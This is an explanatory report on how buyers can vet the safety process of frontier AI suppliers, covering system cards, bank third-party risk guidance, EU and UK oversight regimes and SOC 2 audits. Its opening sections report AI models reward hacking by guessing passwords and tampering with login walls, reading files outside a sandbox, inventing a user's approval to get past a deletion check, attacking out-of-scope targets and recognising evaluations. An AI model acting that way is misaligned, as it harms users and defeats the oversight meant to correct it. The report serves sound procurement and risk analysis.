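# Judging the Safety Process of a Frontier AI Supplier Before Buying

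## What is being judged when a buyer assesses a supplier's process?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The suppliers are the companies that train and release these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses and government agencies pay for access and use the models to write software, search documents, draft letters and operate computer programs. Their staff usually send requests over a network to a model running on someone else's machines, and the buyer gets no copy of it.

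Buyers have long had to rely on work they cannot watch, such as when a bank hands its payments to an outside processor or a defence ministry commissions software. They investigate the firm before signing, a step called due diligence. For a frontier model, due diligence has to cover the product and the supplier's process, meaning how the company trains, tests, releases and changes its models.

### From training to withdrawal

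Training starts with text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the sources as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A system card is the document a supplier publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are one model under two names, with looser safeguards on Mythos for vetted customers. Suppliers rarely give much more detail about training. The news article *Behold Mythos!*, on the earlier Claude 5 pair, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Gaps in the training text can therefore affect customers, who cannot inspect that text. Anthropic warns that output quality varies by language, so English scores may not apply to a firm that works in Danish.

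The model is then tuned. Much of this is done by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can therefore learn bad habits from badly built tasks. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some exercises opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so attempts that guessed common ones, such as "admin123", scored well. In a follow-up test with login walls, every production Claude model searched for credentials in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious tampering in about 20%. Ordinary office work has fewer login walls than that test, but when Anthropic audited its computer-use exercises, it found that around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. The company removed those exercises from future training runs, but this did not change the model it was about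 to sell.

Suppliers test throughout training and again on the release candidate, the version they intend to ship. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Others look for misbehaviour, such as false reports of finished work. Anthropic's main misbehaviour test runs about 4,100 sessions in which one model probes another in staged situations. Its published list of blind spots includes very long tasks, several models working together, and languages other than English, all of which a multinational customer might well need. Outsiders also find problems that the supplier's tests miss. In one of thousands of trials, an external tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

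The supplier builds safeguards around the finished model, including classifiers that screen requests and either block them or pass them to an older model. Anthropic concedes that its classifiers block some harmless work. The switch to an older model is easier to overlook. In one test of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), testers sent coding requests to Fable 5.1, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled 95% of those that were answered. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all the successful attacks went through Opus 4.8. Attack material presumably triggers the switch far more often than normal coding would, but a customer who pays for the newer model can still be exposed to the older model's weaknesses.

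A supplier's staff usually start using a model before its public release, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block the model from internal use, then a period of restricted access, and monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the work. Similar monitoring at Anthropic found a case in which Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a supplier skips internal deployment or does not monitor it, customers will be the ones to discover such workarounds.

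Release gates are points at which a model may go no further until it meets stated conditions, and the release decision is the last of them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve developers. These published policies state which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Nine of the twelve include conditions for halting a deployment. A gate can delay or narrow a release. Anthropic, for example, gave its first Mythos-class model to only a limited group until it had stronger safeguards. A model can also pass a gate with a known weakness. OpenAI released Astra despite reporting that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Customers had no say in that decision, which may have been right, and which OpenAI justified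 by Astra's better behaviour in tests.

The system card is released with the model, but it has limits as a document for buyers. Anthropic's alignment tests focus more on the model itself than on the Claude app or the coding tool that a customer would use. Cards also change after release. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after nineteen days because it had misconfigured the original test, so a buyer who filed the first version has the wrong numbers.

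The supplier monitors use after release, which reduces customers' confidentiality. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 customers had to accept 30-day retention of their data, which some hospitals or law firms could not do.

A model can be changed or withdrawn within days of its release. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model launched with a safeguard that limited some kinds of work without telling the user, as the software blogger Willison (2026) pointed out the next day. On 11 June Anthropic changed how a safeguard behaved. On 12 June access to the model stopped after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive page. Access had returned by July, when Fable 5 accounted for 8% of business spending on Anthropic's models, according to billing data Willison reproduces.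 A company that had already moved a critical task to Fable 5 would have needed a fallback by the fourth day.

### Three questions that buyers merge

A buyer assesses whether the product does the job, whether the service is secure and available when needed, and whether the supplier develops and releases its models with discipline.

A hospital that has doctors grade two hundred machine-drafted discharge letters learns how well the model does that job. It learns about the service by checking encryption, access rights and uptime. Neither exercise would have revealed that half of a supplier's computer-use exercises were flawed, or whether anyone went back to check. A buyer can also reach different verdicts on the job, the service and the process. The June shutdown of Fable 5 was a failure of availability, but it is poor evidence about Anthropic's discipline because a government ordered it. The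 undisclosed safeguard is much better evidence about that discipline, though a trial might never have triggered it.

It is tempting to think that a long enough product trial would settle the matter of discipline as well. The arithmetic is against it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with Astra doing the work, and an automated monitor flagged 34 results as serious, meaning conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. That is a rate of 0.063%. At the same rate, the chance that a buyer's 500-task trial shows no serious failure at all is

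(1 − 34/54,218)^500 ≈ 0.73.

At the rate OpenAI measured, the buyer would need to run about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious failure. If a test of 500 tasks found none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, which is nearly ten times OpenAI's figure. Yet even at OpenAI's rate, a company running 100,000 tasks a month would meet about 63 serious failures monthly. That rate is only a rough guide, since it comes from one company's engineering work and a machine's judgement of it. Anthropic writes that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise them.

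Small changes in the set-up also change failure rates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises for OpenAI's card. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A buyer's trial measures failures under carefully written instructions, but staff will later give the model different ones.

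A buyer's trial can cover only models that already exist, but over a two-year contract the buyer will mostly be using models that did not exist when it signed. Anthropic issued three system cards in twelve weeks: it released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July and the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were added to the Astra card only in late September.

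Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and its short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. This problem should be smaller in a trial on real work. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. But a fully realistic trial needs live systems and real credentials, which a careful buyer would not give to a product it has not yet approved.

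### Process maturity and where the idea came from

The US Defense Department had a similar problem in the 1980s. It was buying software that nobody had written yet, from contractors whose earlier projects had often run late and over budget. Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, put the growth of software costs at about 12% a year. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had begun work, with help from the Mitre Corporation, on a way for the federal government to assess its software contractors. Humphrey's paper was the first statement of the result. It grew into the Capability Maturity Model, which Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, set out in five levels:

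1. Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: basic project management lets teams repeat earlier successes on similar work.
3. Defined: the organisation has one documented standard process, which each project tailors.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and its products and controls both by the numbers.
5. Optimizing: measurements and trials of new ideas feed continuous improvement.

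Paulk and colleagues define process maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". Like them, a buyer needs to distinguish process performance, which is what a project actually achieved, from process capability, which is the range of results to expect from the next one. An assessment of maturity is therefore a forecast, which a buyer of future models otherwise lacks. It also stays current longer than a product test, because most levels take about two years to climb, by Paulk and colleagues' estimate. The definition does not establish that organisations at higher levels get better results, so that needs empirical evidence. For AI suppliers, a coarser scale of four levels is enough, from improvised to measured and corrected.

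Humphrey's best test for the lowest level was to watch the organisation in a crisis. If it drops its procedures and goes back to just coding and testing, its manuals are weak evidence of how it works. For an AI supplier, the equivalent crisis is the week a rival launches. Humphrey also wanted control over changes, and an assurance group 5% to 10% the size of the development staff, with its own reporting line to senior management.

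Two of the early warnings apply directly to purchasing. Humphrey expected data to become less reliable once managers used it to judge the people supplying it, and a supplier that fills in a form to win a contract has the same incentive to distort its answers. Paulk and colleagues complain that users too often mistook the institute's short questionnaire, published as an aid, for the maturity model itself.

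### Buying directly or through an intermediary

Some buyers contract directly with the supplier, while others go through an intermediary, either a cloud company that hosts the model or a software company that builds it into a product such as a legal research tool. The newsletter Natural 20 lists enterprise customers, developers and cloud marketplaces among the outlets for Fable 5. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) distinguishes the model provider from firms that adapt the model, host it or build applications on it. A single purchase can involve all of them.

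The route decides who can answer the buyer's questions.

| Information | Direct purchase | Through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Training, internal tests, incidents | Supplier, which the buyer can ask | Supplier, usually with no contract with the buyer |
| Model version and safeguards in use | Supplier | Split between supplier and intermediary |
| Hardware and serving software | Supplier and its hosts | Often the intermediary |
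| Records of the buyer's requests | Supplier and buyer | Intermediary and buyer, sometimes the supplier |
| Use of the answers | Buyer | Buyer |

The hardware row matters because the same model can behave differently depending on where it runs. Willison recalls a September 2025 Anthropic report on bugs that affected only the models Anthropic ran on TPUs, a type of AI chip. Test results from the supplier's own machines may therefore not hold on an intermediary's. An intermediary may also add its own instructions and filters, or decide when to move customers to a new version.

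A direct customer can learn something about a supplier from its refusal to describe its release gates, but an intermediary that cannot describe them may never have asked the supplier about them.

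## How do bank regulators expect suppliers to be vetted?

Bank regulators have published guidance on how a bank should choose and monitor the outside firms it relies on, which bankers call third-party risk management. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the main US text, the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. It covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, even one with no contract and no payment. A bank that reaches a frontier model through an intermediary should therefore examine both the intermediary and the supplier behind it, which the agencies would class as a subcontractor.

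The guidance is written for banks, and none of its factors is specific to AI. Hospitals, ministries and manufacturers can still use it because, like banks, they are responsible for work that someone else does out of their sight.

### The bank keeps the responsibility

The agencies start from the rule that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and within the law. If a bank uses a model to handle complaints, and the model wrongly tells customers they have missed the refund deadline, the regulator's examiner will take that up with the bank. The bank remains responsible even if it has a claim against the supplier under their contract.

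The agencies expect a bank to vet a supplier more carefully when more could go wrong, and most carefully for "critical activities". These could expose the bank to significant risk if the outside firm fails, have significant effects on customers, or significantly affect the bank's finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities qualify. A bank can easily use the same frontier model for both critical and non-critical activities, for example if one department uses it to tidy meeting minutes and another to decide which card payments to block. The bank should rate each use separately, since a single rating for the model would be too strict for the minutes or too lax for the payments.

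The agencies divide the relationship into five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. In planning, the bank works out why it wants the service, what it will cost, whether its own staff can oversee the work, and how it would move the work elsewhere. For a critical activity, the board may approve the plan. Due diligence comes next, before anyone signs. The contract sets out what the bank is entitled to learn, whether it may audit the supplier, who pays when something fails and how either side can leave. During monitoring, the bank reads reports, meets the supplier, regularly tests its own controls and sometimes tests the supplier's controls directly. At termination, the bank moves the work and gets its data back or has it destroyed.

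Planning the exit first helps a bank prepare for a sudden loss of access. Customers of Fable 5 lost access three days after its launch, and a bank that had waited until the termination stage to consider a replacement would have had no time to choose one.

### What the bank asks before signing

A bank uses due diligence to find out whether the other firm can perform the activity as expected, follow the bank's policies, obey the law and work in a safe and sound manner. The agencies write that past dealings with the firm are no substitute, because the investigation should fit the particular activity. A bank that has rented computers from a cloud company for ten years has learned a good deal about the company's uptime and billing but very little about the frontier model it now offers.

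The 2023 guidance lists fourteen factors, eight of which apply to an AI supplier with little change. The bank checks the supplier's ownership and legal standing, financial condition, experience, information security, ability to recover from disruption, physical security, insurance and commitments to other parties.

Even these familiar factors raise questions about safety. To judge a firm's experience, the agencies suggest comparing its website and marketing with what it actually does. A buyer could likewise check whether the tests in a system card cover the product on offer or only the model alone. For information security, the agencies suggest checking whether the firm's fixes for problems found in testing work and last. For example, Anthropic removed its flawed computer-use exercises, so a buyer should want to know whether the next model tampers less when it meets a login wall.

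The other six factors need more adapting to apply to AI. The quoted words in the second column of the table below come from the agencies. The third and fourth columns contain the adaptation, which no regulator has endorsed.

| Factor | What the bank asks | Equivalent for a frontier AI supplier | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and goals | How might the firm's "current and proposed strategic business arrangements" affect the activity? | Can a partnership, a funding round or a rival's launch shorten safety testing? Who can resist the pressure? | Planned and actual release dates, with the reasons for each change; records of releases that the supplier delayed or narrowed |
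| Risk management | How effective is its "overall risk management, including policies, processes, and internal controls"? | Do release gates ever stop a model? Who can override them, and does anyone independent check? | Gate records for several recent models, including exceptions; findings of internal or outside reviewers, with the follow-up |
| Key personnel | What are "the qualifications and experience of a third party's principals and other key personnel"? | Who runs safety testing, what authority do they have, and who takes over if they leave? | Reporting lines; staffing and turnover in the testing teams; a named deputy; an example of a decision those teams changed |
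| Information systems | Does the firm keep "timely and accurate inventories of its technology and its contractor(s)"? | Can the supplier tell which model version and which safeguards handled a given request on a given day? | A log of versions and safeguard changes; a trace of one of the buyer's own trial requests |
| Incident reporting | Does it have "clearly documented processes, timelines, and accountability" for incidents? | Does misbehaviour by the model count as an incident? How soon do customers hear of it? | The written definition of an incident; redacted reports showing the times of detection, escalation and customer notice |
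| Subcontractors | The agencies look at "how the third party selects and oversees its subcontractors". | Who provides training data, exercises, human graders and hosting, and how does the supplier check their work? | A list of subcontractors by function; acceptance checks on outside material; results of tests on each host's machines |

The strategy row may be the most revealing, though it looks the least technical. Checking the dates around a rival's launch is an easy way to apply Humphrey's crisis test. If a supplier has never moved a release date for safety reasons, its gates probably don't hold back any releases, though it may just have been very lucky.

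The bank and the supplier may mean different things by "incident". A bank thinks first of outages and data breaches, but a frontier model can misbehave while the service runs perfectly, as Fable 5.1 did when it invented a user's words. A supplier could honestly report a month without incidents if its definition excludes such events, so the buyer should read the definition before looking at the number of incidents.

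For risk management, the agencies also mention System and Organization Control (SOC) reports, which are accountants' reports on a service firm's controls. They caution that the bank should consider whether a report's scope is relevant to the activity it is buying.

### Where the questions stop fitting

Due diligence is first supposed to establish that the firm can "perform the activity as expected", which is hard to do for a general-purpose model. A payment instruction names an amount, an account and a date, so a bank and its payment processor can agree afterwards on whether the processor did the job. Such a model has no equivalent specification. The supplier sells the ability to attempt almost any task a customer can describe, and what counts as success depends on who is asking. A good summary of a complaint usually leaves out repetition, but should keep it when the repetition is the customer's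 point.

A supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic can't vouch for how its model will perform on a bank's complaints desk that the supplier has never seen. The bank itself has to specify what the model should do, what it must never do, and how many errors of each kind the bank will tolerate, and then test the model against that specification. The supplier can show how it looks for failures across many uses and what it does when it finds one. Due diligence on a frontier model therefore requires both the bank's performance tests and the supplier's evidence about its process. I expect many buyers to do only one of these and believe they have done both.

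Agencies suggest that the contract include a service-level agreement, which sets measurable standards for a service. For a frontier model, the agreement can easily cover uptime and response speed, but a standard for accuracy is much harder to write. This is a problem because the agencies also warn against measures that reward volume or speed regardless of accuracy.

The five stages also assume that a bank goes on buying roughly what it examined. The agencies suggest that a contract require notice of significant changes, such as mergers, new subcontractors, changes in key staff and other business initiatives. A new model might count as a business initiative, but it would be safer for the contract to name new model versions, changed safeguards and new rules for passing requests to an older model. When a supplier issues three system cards in twelve weeks, as Anthropic did in 2026, a bank can't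 repeat its whole investigation each time. It can examine the supplier's process in depth once, run a short check on each new model, and reopen the larger investigation if it finds something odd.

Planning an exit is also harder with a frontier AI supplier. For purchased software, the agencies suggest an escrow agreement, under which a bank gets the source code if, for example, the vendor becomes insolvent. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model would be its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Few banks could run them, and a supplier that guards its weights against theft is unlikely to place copies in escrow. A more realistic fallback is a second supplier's model that the bank has already tested on the same tasks.

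The 2023 guidance encourages banks to keep a complete inventory of their third-party relationships and to watch for dependence on a single provider. An inventory of contracts can miss that dependence. A bank might buy a legal research tool, a coding assistant and a customer chatbot from three software companies that all use the same frontier model, and a bad update to that model would reach all three products. The inventory therefore needs a column for the underlying model, which the bank can fill in only if each software company discloses it.

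The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, describes these strains in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*. It lists continuous model change, autonomous decisions, concentration, unclear accountability and failures that spread quickly. The association thinks existing risk management can still work if banks adapt it. That seems right for most of the fourteen factors, though banks still won't have a specification to review if the supplier never wrote one.

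### When the supplier will not answer

The agencies expected that banks would sometimes be unable to get the information they want, because an outside firm may have a short history, bar site visits, or be unwilling or not permitted to share what the bank asks for. The bank should then record what it could not find out, assess the resulting risk, and consider how to reduce it. It might find other information, add its own controls or monitoring, or choose another firm.

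If a supplier won't tell a bank how often managers overrode a release gate in the past year, the bank can check published system cards for models released with known weaknesses. This is weaker evidence, because the supplier chooses what to report in the cards. The bank can also require an employee to approve every payment the model proposes. This is a compensating control, a safeguard the buyer adds because it can't check the supplier's own. It limits the damage from a bad release, but the bank still doesn't learn how the supplier handles releases.

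The written record may be important later, because without one, unanswered questions tend to disappear from the file, and a year on the approval looks as if it rested on a full investigation. The agencies also recognise that a bank may have little bargaining power, and they allow banks to pool their enquiries if each bank judges the results against its own use.

### What changed in 2026

US regulators issued three relevant documents in 2026. The earliest, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is a bulletin of 17 April announcing new guidance from the same three agencies to replace a text from 2011. Model risk management is the practice of checking the calculations a bank relies on, such as credit scores. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving".

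The new model guidance covers a bank's old statistical formula for credit scores but not the frontier model it uses to write to customers. The guidance has a section on vendor products, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes its expectations for validating vendors' models as streamlined, but that section doesn't directly help a buyer of a frontier model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Meanwhile, banks have to rely more on the general guidance on outside firms.

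That guidance may soon change as well. On 11 September, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement for the 2023 text. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 text stays in place until they finish the replacement.

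The law firm Morrison Foerster compares the proposed guidance with the current version in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal would replace the five stages with four components: identifying risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, making informed decisions about the remaining risk, and governance. It leaves out the long lists of factors for contract negotiation and monitoring and relaxes the expectation of a complete inventory. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks.

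The proposal would replace the category of critical activities with "higher-risk" relationships. The agencies define these as relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law, or could materially harm the bank's finances where such a disruption is materially likely. Morrison Foerster expects many relationships that banks now treat as critical to meet the new definition. But the definition is awkward to apply to a frontier model that does its job badly without an outage. For example, a model that summarises customers' complaints might leave out the most serious allegation in some of them for six months. Under the 2023 text, the effect on customers could be enough to make the activity critical. Under the proposal, the bank would ask what happens if the relationship is disrupted, but in this example the service keeps running. The bank might still classify the relationship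 as higher-risk, since mishandled complaints can break consumer law, but under this wording it is more likely to focus on outages.

A decent argument for the shorter text is that the agencies want to get away from "check-the-box exercises", and a bank working through fourteen factors could easily spend a week on a supplier's insurance and never ask about its release gates. But naming fewer factors would give buyers less to cite when a supplier resists. With a published list, an employee of a small bank can point to the regulators' own words when a supplier replies that nobody else asks for incident records.

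The proposal is also more relaxed about missing information. It recognises that other factors may make up for an outside firm's short history, its refusal of site visits or its limits on what it can share. The 2023 text already let banks proceed in such cases, so the change is mostly in emphasis. Even so, a supplier would probably face milder consequences for refusing a bank's requests. The bank would remain liable for what its outside firms do in regulated banking work, and Morrison Foerster warns financial technology companies not to expect gentler scrutiny from their bank partners.

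The OCC alone issued the last of the three documents, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. It is a framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, so it covers some of what the April guidance left out.

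The OCC document has sixteen components, and section 2.9 covers third-party and vendor risk in about a page. The OCC groups that section with testing, documentation and internal audit under "assurance," which it describes as evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. That grouping suits a product that keeps changing, because it implies that the bank needs evidence from the supplier after signing as well as before.

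Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) sets out other components that bear on suppliers. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. This is close to the specification that no supplier provides. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Monitoring rare events matters a great deal when a bank uses a model heavily, because an excellent average can hide dozens of serious failures a month.

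The OCC also ties the strength of controls to a system's potential consequences rather than its technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

### What a bank can be made to do

None of these documents is law. The agencies state in a note to the 2023 guidance that it lacks "the force and effect of law" and imposes no new requirements. The April guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The September text is a proposal and would be non-binding even in final form. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against the November framework.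 Banks will presumably read it anyway to learn what an examiner may ask.

The binding duty comes from underlying statutes that require a bank to operate safely and soundly and to obey the law. As part of ordinary supervision, examiners review how a bank manages outside firms, and the agencies can take enforcement action over unsafe or unsound practices. Skipping one of the fourteen factors breaks no rule, but if a bank let an unvetted model move customers' money and the money was misdirected, the bank's failure to investigate the supplier could become evidence of an unsound practice.

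On 27 August 2026, the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets standards for the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix something. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the result as a higher bar for examiners. US banks therefore have more freedom than a year ago to decide how closely to vet a frontier AI supplier, but they remain just as responsible for the outcome.

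### Authorities that can inspect the supplier

Under all the guidance discussed so far, the regulator examines the bank and the bank examines the supplier. Some laws also let authorities examine the supplier directly, with powers that no customer has.

| Regime | How a supplier comes under it | What the authorities can do | Position of frontier AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The European supervisory authorities designate it as critical | Demand information, investigate, inspect, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties | OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 19 designated providers |
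| UK: critical third parties regime | The Treasury designates it | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can set rules, gather information and investigate | No designation of OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known |
| US: Bank Service Company Act | It performs covered services for a bank; no designation is needed | Examine those services as if the bank performed them itself | No examination of OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known |

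DORA comes closest to covering a frontier AI supplier. It has applied since January 2025, and the authorities designate critical providers based on their importance to the financial system, their role in essential activities and how easily banks could replace them. The 19 firms designated in November 2025 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to be designated in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable for this.

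A company may want supervision because a single inspection by a respected authority would help it answer hundreds of banks that now send separate questionnaires. Banks should be careful about what they conclude from such an inspection. Business Quarter notes that direct oversight does not replace their own duties over contracts, continuity and incidents. DORA is also a law about operational resilience, so an inspector could certainly ask how a supplier recovers from an outage. It is much less clear how far the inspector could press the supplier on flawed training exercises, or on a decision to release a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

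Under the present list, a buyer who uses an intermediary may have a cloud company that is under direct European oversight and a model trained by a firm that is not. The group that runs Google Cloud also trains the Gemini models, but the designation of its cloud business should not reassure anyone about how its other teams decide that a model is ready.

Regulators also have less reach over suppliers based abroad. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The same could be true of a European subsidiary of OpenAI or Anthropic, since the parent companies train and release their models from the United States. Cooperation between authorities may help somewhat. In January 2026, the European authorities signed a memorandum with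 their three British counterparts on overseeing critical technology providers.

In the 2023 guidance, the US agencies cite the Bank Service Company Act as a basis for examining work that an outside firm does for a bank. They don't have to put the firm on a list first. The Act was written for clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and similar services, so a model that reconciles a bank's accounts seems to fit, while a coding assistant is more doubtful. Examination findings are normally confidential, so the lack of a public report about a frontier AI supplier is weak evidence that no examiner has looked at it.

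A supplier that regulators can examine may still not be open with its customers. Core service providers run the main account systems of many smaller banks, and regulators often examine them. Yet Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reported regulators' complaint that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Banks therefore still have to negotiate their own access to information.

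In the 2023 text, the agencies recommend that, where relevant, a contract state that the outside firm's work for the bank is subject to regulatory examination, with access to the relevant documents. A bank can start by proposing this clause to a frontier AI supplier, without waiting for a designation, and asking which documents the supplier thinks it covers.

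## What do SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates prove?

When a buyer asks about controls, a supplier will often reply with a SOC 2 report, one of the SOC reports that bank regulators mention. A control is any routine meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as a monthly check of who can open customer records. According to Journal of Accountancy (2026), certified public accountants carry out SOC examinations to evaluate a service firm's controls over its customers' data. The service firm might be a cloud provider or payroll processor. The accountants follow the standards of their professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA).

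A SOC 2 report is an attestation, meaning that an accountant signs an opinion on whether a company's claims about its controls meet the AICPA's criteria. It is not a certification, according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. A company can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report even when the report is full of failed tests, so the buyer has to read it.

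### How the examination works

The company first writes a description of the system, covering the product, the people and software behind it, the outside firms involved and the controls. Its management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. The auditor then designs tests, examines the evidence, lists the result of each test and gives an opinion. The company may add comments at the end, often to explain a failed test, but the auditor doesn't vouch for them.

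The AICPA groups its criteria into five categories.

| Category | What the auditor examines | Example at a frontier AI supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and damage | Who can log in to the servers that hold customers' requests |
| Availability | Whether the service runs as promised | Backups and recovery drills |
| Processing integrity | Whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | Whether the system handles and bills each request exactly once |
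| Confidentiality | Protection of sensitive business information | Deletion of a customer's files on the agreed date |
| Privacy | Handling of personal information, from collection to disposal | Whether staff use chat records only as the privacy notice allows |

Almost every SOC 2 examination covers security. The company being examined chooses which other categories to include, as the accounting firm KSM explains in *What's New With SOC 2*. A supplier can therefore leave out a category in which it expects to do badly, although a buyer will see from the report that it is missing.

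SOC 2 reports come in two types. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* associates Type 1 with suitably designed controls and Type 2 with controls that operated effectively. Suppose a supplier requires two engineers to approve every change to its live service. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether that rule, as of a single date, would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks a sample of changes made over a period, usually three to twelve months, for both approvals. Humphrey worried about organisations that drop their procedures in a crisis. A Type 1 report can't reveal that, and a Type 2 report can do so only if the auditor happens to sample changes made during the crisis.

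### What 25 clean samples show

Suppose the auditor draws 25 changes at random from several thousand and finds both approvals every time. If p is the share of all changes that lacked an approval, the chance of drawing a clean sample is (1 − p)^25. The highest failure rate that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

Up to about 11% of the changes could therefore have gone live without proper approval. If the supplier made 2,000 changes in the period, that could be more than 200. The limit falls to about 5% if the auditor samples 60 changes and finds no failures, and rises to about 18% if the auditor finds one failure in a sample of 25.

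The calculation holds only if the auditor chose the changes at random and would recognise a failure. If the supplier picked the 25 changes, the result is very weak evidence about the rest.

Release gates raise a different problem because suppliers use them so rarely. If a supplier has three major releases in a year, an auditor can examine all three gate decisions and establish whether the supplier followed its procedure each time. But those results don't reliably predict the fourth decision. By the same formula, three clean results out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. A buyer would learn more from the details of one gate record, such as who objected and what happened next, than from a count of completed forms.

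### Subcontractors and the customer's own controls

Most suppliers run at least part of their service on other companies' machines. A supplier can have the auditor examine a subcontractor's controls along with its own, but more often it leaves them out, which accountants call the carve-out method. The supplier then lists the controls it assumes the subcontractor has. An auditor might give a good opinion on a supplier's service without checking the locks on the building that houses the servers. The buyer needs the hosting company's own report for that, and should check that it covers the same services and dates.

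The description also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. A supplier might assume, for example, that a customer closes the accounts of departing staff and keeps its access keys secret. If a hospital lets former employees keep their logins, its patients' records are exposed even if every control at the supplier works. Buyers can easily skip this list, but it is the only part of the report that sets out tasks for them.

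*Demystify SOC 2* (2023), a guide by the accounting firm Moss Adams, advises companies to disclose significant risks and third-party involvement. A frontier model supplier should also disclose where the audited service stops, because it can describe the system that answers customers' requests and leave out the one it uses to train models. The computer-use exercises that Anthropic had to remove were part of training, so an auditor looking only at the customer-facing service would have had no reason to examine them.

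### Reading the reports of OpenAI and Anthropic

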